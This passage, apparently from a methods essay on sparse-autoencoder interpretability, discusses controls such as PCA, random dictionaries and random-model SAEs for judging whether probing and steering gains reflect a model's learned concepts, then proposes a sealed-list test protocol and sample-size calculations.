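FLAS is a real system of roughly this kind, and Jin and colleagues looked inside it afterwards. They ran a ten-step version and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paths for different concepts start in a shared direction, then bend toward separate regions. At the usual strength, the later steps had similarities above 0.7 with one another and below 0.25 with the early steps. In the standard three-step version, the total movements of different tokens had an average similarity of 0.294, where ordinary steering would give 1.

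These findings give some information about how one effective system moves activations. The benchmark win shows that the system is worth analysing, but any understanding of how it works comes from a separate analysis. The findings from that analysis would be almost as informative if FLAS had scored slightly below prompting.

The other case is prompting. Suppose that, across a sealed list of concepts, telling a model to mention a concept such as a bridge works better than any steering method and needs no labels. Premises 1 to 3 hold again, and premise 4 nearly does, because the model surely draws on its own concept of a bridge. But nobody found that concept in the activations, and the person who wrote the prompt knows no more about them than before.

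Jørgensen and Hansen note that the prompting baseline can seem unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. That doesn't matter when choosing a tool, and the baseline is also useful for studying interpretability because it shows what can be achieved with the description and the model's pretraining, without examining the activations. If a steering method only matches prompting, it has no advantage over prompting to explain.

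### Four controls

The remaining rival explanations concern the unlabelled data and the dictionary. Each of four controls shares some of an SAE's advantages and lacks others.

| Control | What it shares with the SAE | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the same activations | The unlabelled data | Sparse features |
| Random dictionary | A long list of candidate latents | Learned directions |
| SAE trained on a randomly initialised model | The text, the architecture and the SAE training | Everything the language model learned |
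| Opaque learner trained on the same activations | The unlabelled data and the amount of training | Units that a person can read |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version that is fitted on 200 million activations and treats each component as a latent. It reconstructs the activations perfectly, but almost all of its components are active on every token. If choosing a few of these components saves as many labels as choosing a few SAE latents, then knowing how activations vary is enough to explain the saving. Kantamneni and colleagues' PCA baseline is a weaker control, because they appear to have fitted it only to the labelled passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds probes on the first component alone and on activations with that component removed, which would show whether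 a single dominant direction produces most of a score.

Comparing against a random dictionary tests whether a method does well only because it has many features to choose from. The comparison has to hold the number of selected features constant. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE latents with neurons and random directions for predicting features of clinical trials. In one task the sparse probe kept 107 SAE latents and 408 random directions, so the main comparison uses only the 107 random directions with the largest weights. The paper also checks whether the units are interpretable. A language model names each unit and writes passages to fit the name, and the unit scores well if it fires more on those passages than on passages written for other names.

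The opaque learner could be an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, or a network trained to predict the activations of a neighbouring passage. A probe on its outputs is trained on the same labels as the SAE probe.

Suppose that, with eight labels, an SAE probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and an ordinary probe has 0.70. Among the controls, the random dictionary scores 0.72, PCA 0.74, the SAE from the random model 0.75 and the opaque learner 0.79. The opaque learner, which nobody can read, achieves 0.09 of the SAE probe's 0.10 lead over the ordinary probe, so the readability of the SAE's concepts contributed at most 0.01. Someone who ran only the ordinary probe for comparison might credit the whole lead to those concepts. The SAE may still have found real concepts, since the opaque learner may have found the same ones in an unreadable form.

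### What the controls have shown

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the most direct test of random dictionaries. They trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama activations in the normal way and compared them with three partly random versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, the second let them move only slightly from their random starting points, and the third kept its encoder random. For each concept, they then chose the latents that best separated the two classes and fitted a probe on those. The table gives the accuracy on the smaller Gemma model for one SAE design, BatchTopK. Guessing would score 0.5.

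| Version | Layer 12, 1 latent | Layer 12, 5 latents | Layer 19, 1 latent | Layer 19, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

The random versions scored lower than the trained SAEs in every column, so Korznikov and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the two match. By their own significance tests, the trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons with one latent. The random encoder is the stricter control for detection, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. It scored 0.08 to 0.12 lower than the trained SAE, but its gain over guessing was still well over half as large. If an SAE scores 0.72, at most the part above the random encoder's score can be credited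 to what the SAE learned.

The choice of metric hides some of the gap. Chanin reran the tests on one unchanged SAE with different seeds. With one latent, two single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but with five latents 0.012 is enough. The 0.03 difference in the table's best-known comparison, 0.72 against 0.69, is below the one-latent threshold, although averaging over three seeds helps. All of these scores also come from one training size per concept, so they don't show whether the trained SAE's lead grows with only four labels, where the theory predicts the biggest benefit.

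Jørgensen and Hansen argue that if steering with a latent produces the concept in its name, the experiment confirms the name in a way that matching labels cannot. Successful steering still doesn't show that training the SAE discovered the direction, because an SAE kept near its random start can support causal edits too. One test by Korznikov and colleagues swaps latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.720 and the version kept near its random start scored 0.728, though a fully random decoder scored only 0.554. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished them.

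The control with a randomly initialised model comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then tested whether a language model could use each latent's written description to tell which marked words had activated it. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger ones. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced every token with fresh noise each time it appeared.

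Latents from random models tended to fire on one word or a handful of words, while those from trained models covered more varied words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. An SAE trained on a random model would therefore probably have a latent for the word "bridge", which could be used to detect "mentions a bridge" from very few labels. It would be unlikely to have a latent for "hints that a bridge is unsafe". A label-budget test that uses a random model as a control should include many concepts like the latter. Heap and colleagues evaluated descriptions and reconstruction, but their main results include no probes on labelled concepts, and so no learning curve for this control.

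Other evidence bears on whether the latents are the model's own. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds and found that between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent of latents had a unique match across seeds, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paper attributes this to many sparse dictionaries describing the same activations equally well. Under that explanation, each dictionary can still be a good description, but it is harder to say that any one of them contains the model's concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes stability across seeds as an extra check, because SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also got high description scores but their latents did not reappear across seeds.

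When researchers build the data themselves, they can count how many true features an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four explained 71 per cent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Real activations have correlations that this data lacked. If the pattern still holds, SAEs are least likely to have latents for rare concepts, which are often the ones with few labels.

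None of these studies includes the opaque learner. The closest is the protein study described earlier, in which the baseline used the same unlabelled data as the SAE and the SAE's lead was small. Until someone runs a closer comparison, premise 4 has no direct support, even where an SAE wins.

### A correct decomposition that loses

Suppose a dictionary is known to contain exactly the features a model uses. Researchers test it on "passages that hint a bridge is unsafe". The model has no single feature for this concept, so it uses separate ones for bridges, rust, inspections and warnings. A probe on a few of the dictionary's latents may do well with eight labels. With 1,024, logistic regression on the raw activations wins because it can also use the many small contributions that the sparse probe drops.

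A method can also win by learning an incidental feature of the dataset, such as newspaper style, if the test passages share it. The correct latents then score lower because they don't respond to style.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even true representations might help probes only mildly, and suggest checking this on toy models with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does something similar with artificial activations. On its 4,096 most common features, logistic regression reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A perfect dictionary would have scored 1, so in this case the SAE lost because its latents were wrong. But every target was one of the underlying features, and the probes had two million labelled activations. Named concepts may not match features so neatly. Chanin gives the example of "the letter L", which a model might represent as capital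 L or lowercase L, and builds test concepts from such combinations. His controls include a perfect dictionary, so researchers can measure how much a correct decomposition loses when the concepts don't match its features.

A loss can be much weaker evidence than a win. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an SAE has or hasn't found the model's concepts. Suppose also that an SAE that has found them wins the test only 40 per cent of the time, because the expected advantage is mild, and one that hasn't wins 10 per cent of the time. A win then raises the probability that the SAE found the concepts from 50 to 80 per cent, while a loss lowers it only to 40. Good controls make it harder for an SAE to win without having found the concepts. If they cut the 10 per cent to 2, a win raises the probability to 95 per cent, while a loss still lowers it only to 38.

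The numbers are invented. A loss at four labels should count for more than a loss at 1,024. If losses on 113 datasets all come from the same dictionaries, they are not 113 separate pieces of evidence, because poor dictionaries would explain them all.

### Concepts nobody has named

SAEs are also defended as a way to find concepts that nobody has thought to name. Both tests start from a named concept, so neither measures this. Kantamneni and colleagues give some evidence that SAEs can do it. The latent that fired on full stops led them to a flaw they hadn't been looking for in the dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. They then found the same flaw with a logistic regression classifier, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the passages where it responded most. They still see advantages in SAEs, because tools for describing latents already exist and a set of latents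 can reveal several patterns, whereas a classifier reveals only its strongest.

They also used the descriptions to repair a probe. They took the eight most useful latents for a task, had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the lower-ranked ones. Keeping one latent out of eight raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the translated "living room" passages and by 0.052 on a harder version of a logical-entailment task. This required readable units, so interpretability deserves the credit. But the gains are small compared with the 0.35 that the "living room" latent lost when the passages were translated.

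The controls matter for discovery too. About 30 per cent of latents with a random encoder got description scores above 0.7, so a list of persuasive descriptions is weak evidence that an SAE has discovered anything. Descriptions can also be wrong about good latents. One latent identified texts about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A fair test of discovery would count the surprising claims that hold up on new text and compare that count with the number simpler tools produce in the same time.

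### A combined protocol

The following procedure tests all four premises together.

1. Fix the claim. The researchers write down the range of budgets, the score, the way they will average it and the smallest lead that would matter. An example is a lead of at least 0.05 in mean AUROC from 1 to 64 labels, with every doubling weighted equally.
2. Tune everything equally on development concepts. The method, the baselines and the controls get the same number of candidate settings and the same computing time. Ideally, someone who wants the baselines to win tunes them.
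3. Freeze the entries, as in the sealed test proposed earlier. Any rule for choosing latents, cut-offs or steering strengths must use only labels within the budget.
4. Reveal the outsider's sealed list of concepts, with their descriptions and labelled passages.
5. Run budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 labels. All entries get the same passages. At budget 0 they get only the description. The single label at budget 1 is a positive example, and every entry can use the same pool of unlabelled passages in place of negatives. From budget 1 upwards, the organisers run each entry with and without the description.
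6. Let the baselines use the description too, by learning from examples that a language model writes to match it. The organisers report the generated examples in a separate column, next to the labels that each entry used for other concepts.
7. Run the four controls at every budget, with the same selection rule and the same number of selected latents as the SAE.
8. Compute the agreed summary once, and publish the scores for every concept, including the losses.

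A random dictionary takes little compute to add, but an SAE for a random model and an opaque learner each need a full training run. A team that can't do those training runs can still run the protocol, as long as it claims only premises 1 to 3.

### How many concepts

The list has to be long enough for the lead that the researchers hope to detect. Jin and colleagues scored FLAS on 500 held-out concepts and found a standard deviation of 0.221 across them. The standard error of an average over $m$ concepts is

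$$\frac{0.221}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is 0.010 for 500 concepts and 0.022 for 100. An average of 1.00 over 100 concepts therefore has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.04.

Adding concepts lowers the standard error more than adding prompts per concept. Each concept's score is an average over ten prompts, and scores within a concept have a standard deviation of about 0.43. With 100 concepts, doubling the prompts to 20 would lower the standard error from 0.022 to about 0.020. Doubling the concepts to 200 instead would lower it to 0.016 with the same number of generated responses.

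A comparison depends on how much the difference between two methods varies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lead of $\delta$ at the 5 per cent level, researchers need about

$$m = \frac{7.85\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

concepts, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference. If the two methods face separate lists, $s^2$ is twice $0.221^2$. If they face the same list, $s$ is smaller, and the paired comparisons between versions of FLAS imply a value of about 0.2.

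| Lead to detect | Concepts per method, separate lists | Concepts, same list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 77 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 307 | 126 |
| 0.022 | 1,585 | 649 |

FLAS's lead over prompting on the larger Gemma model is the smallest in the table. Two versions of FLAS probably succeed and fail on more of the same concepts than FLAS and prompting do, so a shared list likely needs somewhat more concepts than the last column shows. Near-duplicate concepts raise the number further because they add less information than independent ones.

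The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Testing more concepts won't reveal that variation, so the designers have to train several copies of the system. For detection, the spread will differ from 0.221 and will be larger at small budgets, so the designers should estimate it from the development concepts before deciding how many concepts to test.

### Reading the result

In the table below, a method wins on labels if it beats the tuned baselines at small label budgets on the kinds of concept used to develop it. It wins on new concepts if it beats them on the sealed list, using whatever labels or descriptions the organisers supply. The last column applies when at least one control does about as well as the method.

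| Outcome | What it supports if the method also beats the controls | What it supports if a control keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on labels only | The method found useful structure for familiar kinds of concept, and its design may be tuned to them | Unlabelled data or a long list of candidates saves labels on those concepts |
| Wins on new concepts only | The method has a general way of getting from a description or a few examples to the activations, with no saving of labels on familiar concepts | Training on other concepts, or the language model's pretraining, transfers well |
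| Wins on both | The method probably found structure in the model that matches concepts people name, which is the best case for crediting interpretability | The method is a good tool, and the control shows which ingredient explains the win |
| Wins on neither | The method is not the best choice for detecting or steering named concepts, but it may have found real features that don't match them | The test gives no sign that the method found the model's concepts, and it may still help to discover unnamed ones |
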